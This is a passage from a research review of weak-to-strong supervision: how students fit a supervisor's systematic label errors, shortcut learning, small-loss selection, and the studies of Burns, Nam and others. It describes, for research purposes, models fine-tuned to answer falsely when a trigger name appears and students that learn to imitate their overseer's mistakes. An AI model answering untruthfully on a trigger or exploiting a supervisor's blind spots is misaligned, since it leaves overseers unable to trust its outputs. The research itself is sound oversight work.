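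Suppose the error rule lies along a direction with λ = 2 and the true rule along one with λ = 1. The network has fitted 90% of the error rule at t = 1.15 and 90% of the true rule at t = 2.3. If the two values were swapped, it would fit the true rule first. A random error along a direction with λ = 0.01 would take until t = 230 to reach 90%. Random errors are learned so much later that the exact speeds hardly matter, but a modest difference in salience can make the network learn a rule-based error before the truth.

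### Shortcuts that networks fit first

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) studied the order in which networks learn a shortcut and the intended feature. In their Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour in most of the training images. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object mostly appears with one kind of image damage. For the results below, 99% of the training images followed the pattern. The test images contained every combination equally often, so the shortcut did not help on them.

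| What the network had to name | Shortcut | Test accuracy, trained with the shortcut | Test accuracy, trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

Colour and digit predict each other equally well, but only one of them lowers accuracy on the balanced test images when used as a shortcut for the other. Nam and colleagues call shortcuts that lower this accuracy malignant and the rest benign. They conclude that a shortcut is malignant when it is easier to learn than the intended feature.

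The training losses show the same difference. With a malignant shortcut, the loss on images that fit the shortcut quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first, and started to fall only once the loss on the fitting images was close to zero. The rise makes sense, since a network that has learned to classify digits by colour is confidently wrong about a digit in an unusual colour. With a benign shortcut, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

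All the labels here were correct, so the experiment doesn't directly show a network fitting wrong labels early, but it suggests that a network would do so if the errors followed colour. Suppose most 7s are green, and a supervisor misled by the colour labels a green 3 as "7". This image fits the pattern of green images labelled "7", so its loss should fall along with theirs. A green 3 with the correct label is an exception to the pattern, and its loss stays high. Small-loss selection would keep the mislabelled 3 and discard the correctly labelled one.

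If the task were to name the colour, and a supervisor sometimes labelled by the digit instead, a network would probably learn the colours first. Small-loss selection could then work, even though the errors follow a rule.

Shah and colleagues found that a network can rely on a simple feature so heavily that it uses none of the others. They built datasets from one simple feature and many complex ones, any one of which was enough to predict every label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones left its predictions unchanged. This held even with 249 complex features.

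They repeated the test with a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100% but needed a boundary of six pieces. Networks with one or two hidden layers still relied only on the simple feature and reached 94% to 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorized most of the examples that the simple feature gets wrong. Networks memorize random label errors in the same way, but these examples were labeled correctly. When the simple feature was removed from the data, the same networks reached 100% on new examples.

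Training several networks independently and combining their predictions didn't solve the problem, because the combined network still ignored every complex feature. This counts against co-teaching, since the networks all relied on the same feature despite their different starting weights.

These datasets are artificial, and real features rarely differ so clearly in complexity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier evidence came from partly synthetic data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. They propose one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also do harm when the data contains no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can disadvantage a group of examples just because that group is more complex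 for the network, even when all groups are the same size. Small-loss selection would then tend to discard correctly labelled examples from that group, as co-teaching did with the rare classes of skin lesion.

### Shortcuts in language tasks

Language models can learn shortcuts early too. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words, such as "not", occur much more often with one of these labels than with the others. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) ranked the words in a large dataset by how strongly they were associated with each label, then identified the words that most influenced the predictions of BERT, a pretrained language model. In 51.3% of the examples, at least one of the two most influential words was among the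 5% most strongly associated with a label.

Du and colleagues report that their models learned these words very early in training, while the loss was falling fast, and learned rarer and more informative words gradually. Their method may exaggerate this order, because they kept the pretrained part of the network fixed during the first epoch, so the model could use only features it already had from pretraining. However, one would expect salience to work this way, with the network starting from whatever features are already available.

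In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared three shortcuts for finding answers in a text. The shortcuts were to look in the first sentence, to look in the sentence most similar to the question, and to pick the only name or number of the right type. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, using only questions for which all three shortcuts worked, then tested them on questions for which only one did. The models did best when only the first-sentence shortcut worked, and most of that ability appeared within several hundred training steps.

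An experiment by Shinoda and colleagues with multiple-choice questions separates simplicity from salience. The models could learn to choose the option containing a particular word that often appears in correct options, or the option that shares the most words with the text and the question. Shinoda and colleagues measured how easy each shortcut was to learn by estimating how many bits it takes to send the answers to someone who trains a model on them as they arrive. The faster the model learns, the fewer bits are needed. On one of the datasets, BERT needed about 520 bits when the particular-word shortcut worked and 4,160 when the shared-words shortcut did. The particular word was easier by this measure, and the models relied on it more by the end of training, but at the very start they relied more on shared words. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the models may already be able to recognize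 shared words, whereas it takes hundreds of steps to discover which particular word is useful.

Salience also varies between students. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture but different pretraining, and RoBERTa did better on questions where none of the three shortcuts worked. The same wrong labels could therefore mislead one student early and another late, so a test result from one student may not hold for another.

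Counterexamples can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, but the model may need many of them. When Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples among 5,000 training questions, BERT did equally well on questions with and without the first-sentence shortcut only when 70% were counterexamples. Shortcuts that were harder to learn needed even more, so a shortcut that a model learns quickly isn't necessarily the most difficult to remove. But small-loss selection makes counterexamples rarer, because a model that uses the shortcut has high losses on them.

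### How long the shortcut stays ahead

Lim and colleagues explain the early lead with the same formula for shrinking residuals. (The NTK in their title is the neural tangent kernel, a table of similarities between examples that a network's gradients define, like the matrix K in the earlier derivation.) They analyse a linear network trained on examples that form round clusters. A cluster that contains a share π of the examples and has its centre at distance d from the origin gives rise to a direction with

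λ = πd² + σ²

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. This version assumes that the centres lie in perpendicular directions. Take two clusters that contain 95% and 5% of the examples, with d = 1 and σ² = 0.1. Their λ values are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the larger cluster seven times as fast. If most examples have the shortcut, they form the larger cluster.

At the end of training under the squared loss, the magnitude of each direction's weight in the final output is πd / (πd² + σ²). This gives 0.90 for the large cluster and 0.33 for the small one, so the imbalance shrinks but doesn't disappear. If the examples within each cluster were nearly identical, both weights would be close to 1.

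To apply the theory to real photographs, Lim and colleagues define the availability of a set of labels. They average the λ values, weighting each direction by how much of the labels lies along it, and divide the result by the square root of the sum of the squared λ values. For the 100 dogs, availability is 0.995 if every dog gets the same label and 0.01 if the labels split the dogs into two random halves. Lim and colleagues used a pretrained 18-layer network on two sets of photographs. One shows waterbirds and landbirds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds. The other shows faces to be sorted by hair colour, and most of the blond people in it are women. In both sets, the labels that a shortcut would give had higher availability than the correct labels.

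They found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so availability is more useful for confirming a suspected shortcut than for finding an unknown one. They also note that it can miss a shortcut when the correct labels correlate with a stronger shortcut.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on a two-class version of Colored MNIST. The network learned the colour quickly, but the digit became more important later in training. An early shortcut therefore doesn't always determine the final result, at least when the labels are correct and the digit predicts them better than the colour does. If a supervisor's errors follow the colour, the digit's advantage shrinks or disappears.

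They also found that adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on the colour, although the noise was unrelated to the label. One of their theorems, which describes a table of similarities as a few patterns of strength β plus random noise of strength σ, suggests why. In a large dataset, a pattern can be recovered from the noisy table only if β is greater than σ. The squared overlap between the pattern and the recovered direction is then 1 − σ²/β². Suppose the shortcut has β = 2 and the truth has β = 1.2. With σ = 1, their squared overlaps are 0.75 and 0.31. With σ = 1.3, the shortcut's squared overlap is still 0.58, but the truth can no longer be recovered.

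Smaller training batches, by contrast, reduced their network's reliance on the colour. Their theory for this result models the training examples as players in a game and assumes the network already has separate parts for the shortcut and the intended feature. That is a strong assumption for an ordinary network, so the measurement is better evidence than the proof.

### An example with 100 answers

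Suppose a supervisor grades 100 answers as good or bad and tends to call long answers good. Length and truth agree for 70 of them, and the supervisor labels these correctly. They conflict for the other 30, where the supervisor wrongly goes by length on 20 and gets 10 right. Length therefore predicts 90 of the labels, while the truth predicts only 80.

A student that fits these labels will tend to follow length, even if length isn't more salient than truth. If "good" is coded as +1 and "bad" as −1, and the student predicts each label from a weighted sum of length and truth, also coded as +1 or −1, the weights with the smallest squared loss are 2/3 for length and 1/3 for truth. Its predictions therefore follow length in all 30 conflicts. If length is also more salient, the student learns to follow it sooner.

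Suppose a student has learned to predict labels from length and gives each prediction a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.105 on each of 90 answers and 2.303 on each of the other 10. If the error rate is known to be 20%, small-loss selection keeps the 80 answers with the smallest losses. Because 90 answers are tied for the smallest loss, the table shows the average result of breaking ties at random.

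| Answers | Length and truth | Supervisor's label | Loss | Kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Agree | Correct | 0.105 | 62 |
| 20 | Conflict | Wrong | 0.105 | 18 |
| 10 | Conflict | Correct | 2.303 | 0 |

The share of wrong labels rises from 20% to about 22%. A different cut-off wouldn't help, since keeping 90 or 50 answers would also leave about 22% of them wrong.

The increase is only two percentage points, but the selection has removed every counterexample to the length rule. A student can therefore fit the remaining labels perfectly by learning only that rule. If it follows length on new answers of the same kind, it is right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the supervisor. If a student trained on true labels would reach 100%, the PGR is −50%.

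The same procedure works when the errors are random. Suppose 20 of the 100 labels are wrong by chance, and the student has learned the truth and gives each true label a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 0.223 on each correct label and 1.609 on each wrong one, so keeping the 80 labels with the smallest losses removes every error.

Someone who looks only at the losses would probably trust the wrong student more. The student that follows length has losses in two groups, 0.105 and 2.303, which are further apart than the 0.223 and 1.609 of the student that learned the truth. Its average loss on the 100 biased labels is also lower, at 0.33, whereas a student that had learned the truth would average 0.50.

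### Giving more weight to large losses

Nam and colleagues do the opposite of small-loss selection. They train two networks at the same time, one to rely on the shortcut and the other to learn mainly from examples that the first gets wrong.

The first network uses a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the given label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. Training therefore concentrates on examples the network already predicts well. Other researchers had introduced this loss in 2018 for training with noisy labels, where it reduces the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability. Nam and colleagues use the same effect to make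 a network more biased.

The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but multiplies each example's loss by

weight = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks on that example. The weight is close to 1 if the first network does much worse than the second, and close to 0 if it does much better.

In the example of the 100 answers, suppose the first network is the student that has learned length, and the second is still undecided, with a loss of 0.693 on every answer. The 90 answers that fit the length rule get a weight of 0.13 each, and the 10 exceptions get 0.77. The wrong labels now have 13% of the total weight instead of 20%. Among the answers where length and truth conflict, the correct labels have nearly three times the total weight of the wrong ones, although there are only half as many of them, so the weighted loss favors learning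 the truth over length.

When 99% of the training images fitted the shortcut, this approach raised accuracy from 50.34% to 74.01% on Colored MNIST and from 22.72% to 41.37% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour and the shortcut was gender, it raised accuracy from 70.25% to 84.24%. The approach works only if the first network is strongly biased. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy, it partly learned the digits too, and the second network was no better than an ordinary one on Colored MNIST.

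With random label errors, the strategy would harm training by giving wrong labels more weight. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong by chance, and the first network assigns each true label a probability of 0.8. The weights are then 0.24 for a correct label and 0.70 for a wrong one, which raises the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 20% to 42%. Generalized cross-entropy would probably make the first network more confident. At a probability of 0.99, the wrong labels would have 94% of the weight, and the second network would learn mostly from errors.

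Nam and colleagues relate their loss curves to Arpit and colleagues' work on noisy labels, and explain both by networks' tendency to learn easy patterns first. However, the two lines of research draw opposite conclusions about the examples learned last, and each is right for its own kind of data. Small-loss selection, which is meant for noisy labels, treats these examples as probable mistakes, while in the biased datasets that Nam and colleagues study, they are the most informative examples.

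### Why the labels cannot settle the question

The 100 answers show why we can't reliably choose a strategy for a dataset by analysing the losses alone, however good the analysis.

A supervisor could give the same answers the same labels in two different worlds. In the first, the supervisor is biased towards long answers, so 20 labels are wrong and the 10 exceptions to that bias are correct. In the second, longer answers really are better, perhaps because the task rewards completeness. The supervisor is then right about 90 answers and wrong about 10, and what counted as "truth" in the first world is just another property of the answers.

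Training uses only the answers and the labels, which are the same in both worlds, so a student with the same starting weights and batch order has the same gradients, losses at every step and final predictions. Anything computed from these is also identical, including averages over epochs, agreement between two networks and accuracy on held-out labels from the same supervisor. These quantities therefore can't be used to decide whether to discard the 10 exceptions, which is right only in the second world, or give them more weight, which is right only in the first.

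In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem in data with correct labels. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all predicted the training labels, so the training data did not distinguish the intended feature from the others. A biased supervisor makes the problem worse, because the shortcut then predicts the labels better than the intended feature does.

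The missing information has to come from outside the supervisor's labels, and a few reliable labels may be enough. In the first world, 20% of the supervisor's labels are wrong, so an expert who checks ten random answers has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. But for some of the tasks that Burns and colleagues had in mind, there may be no expert who can judge the answers.

Otherwise, people have to rely on an assumption about the task or the student. Nam and colleagues say that their method needs a person to judge whether the dataset has a shortcut of the kind they describe. The choice of network can also build in an assumption. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, couldn't have used the position of the stars and moons. Pretraining may also help if it has made the quality of an answer more noticeable to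 the student than its length, but that has to be tested for each student and each kind of error.

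## Language models trained on labels with designed errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the structure of a supervisor's errors matters by keeping the share of wrong labels fixed and changing only which labels were wrong. They ran three sets of these experiments, described in an appendix to their December 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalization.

### Errors that a linear probe can and cannot reproduce

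The simplest experiments used linear probes. A linear probe classifies an input by a weighted sum of the features, or numbers, that a frozen model computes from it. Here the features came from a medium-sized model of the GPT-4 family, and the inputs came from SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each supervisor was a probe that used only the first k features, and its student was a probe that used more. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples, had them label the other 13,000, and trained the students on those labels.

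A student of this kind can reproduce its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, by using the supervisor's weights and setting the remaining weights to zero. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them on many more test questions than the supervisors answered correctly. A student that never made a mistake would agree with an 80% accurate supervisor on 80% of questions, so any agreement above that level includes shared mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data were finite and training lightly penalized large weights.

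For comparison, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as accurate as those of each supervisor. The students became much more accurate than these labels. No weighted sum of the features predicts which labels are flipped, and among similar questions the correct labels still outnumber the flipped ones. A probe with enough weights could still memorize the flips, but this one has too few for 13,000 examples. With 1,000 features, a least-squares fit to pure noise would capture only 1,000/13,000, or about 8%, of the noise. More examples shrink this share, whereas with a supervisor the student can imitate, more examples bring the student closer to the supervisor's mistakes.

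The probes therefore provide little evidence about fitting order. They filter out random errors because they lack the capacity to memorize them, not because training stops before they can. Burns and colleagues used standard logistic regression, which minimizes the loss, and reported only the results after training.

They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a probe with 300 features. A student that had all the features reached roughly the probe's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones. The PGR can be fairly high in such a case, even though the student has corrected none of the probe's own mistakes. Suppose the probe is 80% accurate and random flips change 20% of its labels, which leaves 68% of them correct. If the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets back to 80% has a PGR of 55%.

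Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive the same contrast for squared loss. Let f be the true function and e the supervisor's error. For any function, let P keep the part that the student can represent and Q the rest. With double bars for the average square, the simplest version of their result is

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

The student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest, but it also misses any part of the truth that it can't represent. If it can represent the supervisor's outputs completely, as in the probe experiment, ‖Qe‖² equals ‖Qf‖² and the student is no more accurate than the supervisor. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

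They also construct two possible truths, with the same supervisors and trained students, that could not be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data. Under one, a student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and under the other it is 3 lower. As with the 100 graded answers, the missing information has to come from true labels.

### Six kinds of error at the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues then used fine-tuning, which changes the language model itself, on yes-or-no questions made from ordinary text datasets. For each dataset, they took the labels of a small supervisor model and built five other label sets with exactly the same error rate by flipping a chosen subset of the true labels. The right-hand column below gives what a student would have to learn to reproduce the errors on new prompts.

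| Which labels are wrong | What predicts the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the small supervisor gets wrong | The small model's weaknesses |
| A random subset | Nothing |
| The longest prompts | The true answer and the length |
| The shortest prompts | The true answer and the length |
| Those on which a large model trained on true labels is least confident | The true answer and how hard the question is |
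| Those on which that model is most confidently correct | The true answer and how easy the question is |

The PGR varied widely between these label sets, although all were equally accurate. On three datasets, Burns and colleagues also plotted how agreement between student and supervisor changed during training. When the labels contained the small model's own errors, the student often generalized beyond its supervisor at first and then learned the supervisor's mistakes. This overfitting came much faster when the errors fell on the longest prompts. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training.

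Rising agreement with the supervisor's labels can mean that accuracy is rising or falling, depending on the errors. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, agreement on new prompts can't rise much above the 80% that a perfect student reaches, so higher agreement means higher accuracy. If the errors are on the longest 20% of prompts, a perfect student also agrees with 80% of the labels, but a student can reach 100% agreement by learning the errors, which lowers its accuracy to 80%. Someone who sees only the supervisor's labels would see an improvement in both cases.

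Burns and colleagues also trained for only a few epochs. During the first epoch, a student can't have memorized the label of an example it hasn't yet seen, so it can only fit errors that follow a pattern. Random errors were therefore far less likely to do harm here than in the image experiments that ran for 200 or 300 epochs, which may explain part of the contrast.

The experiment is direct evidence that the useful period before a student learns its supervisor's errors is shorter when the errors are easier to predict. It doesn't show a student learning the errors before the truth, and flipping labels is a rather mild way to introduce a bias. Suppose the longest 20% of prompts have flipped labels, true and false answers are equally common at every length, and the student can only add separate contributions from truth and length. With answers coded as +1 and −1, its best least-squares prediction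 is 0.6 times the truth, whatever the length. It reproduces none of the flipped labels, because it would have to reverse the truth on long prompts only, which it can't do by adding the two contributions.

A supervisor who prefers long answers is easier to imitate. Suppose it labels the longest 40% of prompts "correct" and labels the rest truthfully. Half of the long ones should have been "incorrect", so 20% of the labels are wrong, as before. The best prediction is now 0.6 times the truth, plus 1 if the prompt is long. For a long prompt whose true label is "incorrect", this gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is positive, so the same limited student reproduces every one of the supervisor's errors. A real language model can combine features, so the contrast would be less sharp, but I expect the biased supervisor would harm the model sooner than the flipped labels did.

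### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the last set of experiments, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answer as easy to copy as they could by stating it at the end of every prompt, for example with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" They did this because their students were not very good at imitating small models, whereas a future model trained on human text may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

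With ordinary training, the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, which rewards a student for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor, the average was 0.046, with a stated uncertainty of ±0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Results differed widely between tasks, and the confidence loss still helped noticeably on several of them.

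The rule "repeat the stated answer" is simple, has no exceptions in the training data and depends only on words in the student's input. Once a student has learned it, small-loss selection can no longer rank the examples, as with any fully predictable supervisor. But the PGR describes the student after training, so the student may have followed the truth briefly before learning the rule. The test is also extreme because the student could read the answer, while a student of a human supervisor would have to work out what the human would say.

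A student that gives wrong answers may still represent the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers still usually found the correct answer. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC (the probability that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one) between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than the probe's training questions. These models still needed to represent the correct answers for prompts without "Bob", but a student whose supervisor is always biased may have less need to do so.

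### Later experiments with planted errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact* trains very small language models on data in which correct and false answers are equally common. It compares errors that follow a consistent false rule with random errors.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that when the training errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, where 50% would mean no preference. When the errors followed one false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at four model sizes. The false answers were slightly shorter, but among answers of equal length the share was still only 46.7% to 49.3%, so being true gave an answer no advantage in itself.

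The same experiments also used several false rules at once. When the correct answer was compared with a single false one, models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the correct answer 47.0% of the time under one false rule and 79.1% under two. The correct answer's share of the total probability was almost the same in both cases, at 47.9% and 47.8%. The preference rose because the false answers split their share of the probability, not because the models had become better at finding the truth. This fits Gui and colleagues' finding that what matters is how common one particular wrong label is. Models this small lack the knowledge that a large pretrained student brings to the task, so the result shows the effect of the labels alone.

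Results on arithmetic are similar. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes small models that learn to add short numbers, then label longer sums for their own further training. Planted errors that removed one to three digits from the last three positions, or randomly shifted the last three digits up or down by one, did more harm than replacing the whole answer with a random number. In a separate test, the models tolerated random answers to 80% of the 19-digit sums, although they also trained on shorter sums with mostly correct answers. Their own mistakes did more harm than random labels of similar accuracy, but this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of error structure, because the models already tended to make those mistakes.

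One clear exception comes from medical imaging. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares the labels of BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, with true labels corrupted at random to the same error rate. On tissue images with 27.2% wrong labels and ten true labels to help, students reached an AUC of 0.844 with BiomedCLIP's errors and 0.946 with random ones. On skin lesions with 20.5% wrong labels, BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC by about 0.19 more than random ones with up to 100 true labels, and by 0.075 more with 1,000. But on chest X-rays, where one image can have several of 15 labels, BiomedCLIP's errors were less harmful than random ones, by 0.027 to 0.044.

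Rare findings may explain the reversal. If 5% of X-rays show a certain disease and 28.3% of the labels are flipped at random, only about 12% of the images labelled with the disease have it. A supervisor with the same overall error rate could be right much more often when it labels an image with the disease. Equal accuracy is therefore an incomplete control when the classes differ greatly in size.

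*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on which planted features are salient to a language model. Canavan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem without any labels for those problems. They added a distraction to one of the solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The agreeing character resembles the sentence that Burns and colleagues added to their prompts, but here it was unrelated to the correct answer and no supervisor rewarded it. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods.

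The other study, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), trained reward models on human preferences with a share of the labels swapped at random. Reward models score answers by how much people would like them. With 30% of the labels swapped, one model still picked the preferred answer more than 61% of the time. With half swapped, the labels carry no information, but the scores still ordered the answers by length. So if a supervisor prefers long answers, the student would already lean the same way.

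### The missing experiment

Burns and colleagues didn't select examples by their loss in any of their experiments. The closest method they tried was generalized cross-entropy, which gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns low probability. On labels from real small models, it did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Adding random errors to such labels made students worse at reproducing them, especially early in training, but didn't improve the students' final accuracy. One would expect this from the probe with 300 features, since the added noise leaves the systematic errors in place.

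The tools for a direct test exist. The research group EleutherAI found weak-to-strong generalization on 21 text datasets with two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. *Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) adapts co-teaching to language models that also take images as input. Both networks have to start from the same pretrained model, so the method shuffles their training data separately to make them differ. They differ less than networks that start from separate random weights, so two students trained this way seem even more likely to learn a supervisor's rule at the same time.

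The experiment would train every student on a few of these datasets with 20% of the labels wrong. The errors would be placed in four ways: at random, on the longest prompts, by the supervisor that calls the longest 40% "correct", and by a real small model. For the biased supervisor, the experiment would also vary how consistently the rule applies and how salient length is. Before each training step, it would record the loss on the new examples and compute how often a wrong label has a higher loss than a correct one. At 100% the ranking is perfect, at 50% it is no better than chance, and below 50% it favours the wrong labels.

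For the biased supervisor, this number shows what the student learned first. If the student has learned only the truth, every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one, and the number is 100%. If it has learned only that long prompts are "correct", the wrong labels tie with the 20% of examples that are long and truly correct, and have lower losses than the 60% that are short. With ties counted as half, the number is 12.5%. In that case, keeping the 80% of examples with the lowest losses would raise the share of wrong labels from 20% to 25%.

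Each student would then train on the small-loss selection. Other students would train on a random selection of the same size, on all the labels, or on the examples with the largest losses. The random selection is needed because discarding data shortens training, and the effect of shorter training could be mistaken for a benefit of the ranking. The true labels would be used only to score the results. The selection would use the true error rate, so a bad estimate of that rate couldn't explain a failure.

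If the number starts near 100% for the biased supervisor and falls later, pretraining has made the truth salient enough that selection could work, and the remaining problem is finding the right moment without true labels. If it is below 50% from the first few hundred steps, no choice of moment or cut-off will help. The result may well differ between students, so the experiment would need several, including some that are good at predicting their supervisor.

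## Language models trained on the errors of real weaker supervisors

A real small model's mistakes fall between the random flips and the length rules of the designed-error experiments. They come from the model's weaknesses, so another model could learn to predict them, but no short rule describes them. Burns and colleagues measured how far large students overcame such mistakes on three kinds of task: yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, chess puzzles in which the student names the best move, and reward modelling, in which the student predicts which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

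Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On the language questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10%. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward modelling results as an open question.

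### A stopping point that the supervisor's labels miss

The students trained on limited data for only one to five epochs. Even so, when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell. In reward modelling, the fall began well before the end of the first epoch. That is too early for memorization to explain it, so the student was probably learning a pattern shared by the supervisor's mistakes.

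On the language questions, stopping each student at its highest true accuracy gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when the student agreed best with held-out supervisor labels. Stopping by the supervisor's labels therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain. On reward modelling, stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 5 points. Burns and colleagues note that these peaks may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck.

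Choosing the checkpoint that agrees most with the supervisor's labels can mean choosing a less accurate student. Suppose the supervisor answers 78 of 100 questions correctly. At one checkpoint, the student answers 85 correctly and agrees with the supervisor on 81. At a later checkpoint, it answers 82 correctly and agrees on 86, because it has learned four more of the supervisor's mistakes.

True labels would solve this, but it takes a fair number of them. If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 accuracy points apart, 15 points of PGR amount to three points of accuracy. If two checkpoints give different answers to 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 3.2 points with 100 true labels, as large as the three-point difference to be detected. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is one point.

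### Imitation or shared difficulty

Students agreed with their supervisors on many questions across all three tasks and all model sizes, and often on noticeably more questions than the supervisors answered correctly. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that students imitate some of their supervisors' mistakes.

Another explanation is that the same questions are hard for both models. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a student answers 80 correctly, and the student's 20 mistakes all fall among the supervisor's 30. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the two agree on 70 + 20 = 90 questions. This would look like imitation even if the student had never seen the supervisor's labels. To separate the two explanations, one would train the same model on true labels and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes it still makes. If the student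 trained on the supervisor's labels repeats more of those mistakes, only the excess can come from the supervisor.

The same ambiguity affects the study's most encouraging result. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although larger models have more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. But on yes-or-no questions, a student that disagrees with a supervisor's mistake gives the right answer. So the result also means that larger students are more accurate on questions a small model gets wrong, which one would expect whatever labels they had trained on.

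The fall in accuracy late in training is better evidence of imitation. If a student answers a question correctly halfway through training and later switches to the supervisor's wrong answer, difficulty doesn't explain the switch, because the question hasn't become harder. The designed-error experiments also suggest imitation, since the speed of the fall in those experiments depended on which labels were wrong.

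Burns and colleagues also found the trend with model size when they measured cross-entropy loss instead of agreement. On questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students had a higher loss on the supervisor's answer. Small-loss selection requires a high loss on wrong labels, but it also requires a lower loss on correct ones, for individual examples and during training. Burns and colleagues measured the losses on test questions and didn't report how often a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one.

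Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how shared mistakes relate to the student's improvement. They started from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the overlap that two accurate models have by chance. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and make their mistakes independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share

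c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the questions. If the observed share is c_obs, the similarity is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). For the supervisor and student above, c_exp is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 and c_obs is 0.90, so the similarity is 0.28/0.38, or 0.74. The measure that Goel and colleagues use extends this to the models' probabilities, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. As the example shows, a high similarity can arise from difficulty alone.

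Goel and colleagues compared each supervisor with its student before the student had trained on the supervisor's labels, so imitation can't have affected the similarity. They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language datasets. The more similar the two models were on a task, the less the student gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85. Most of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. After they controlled for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in the students' gains.

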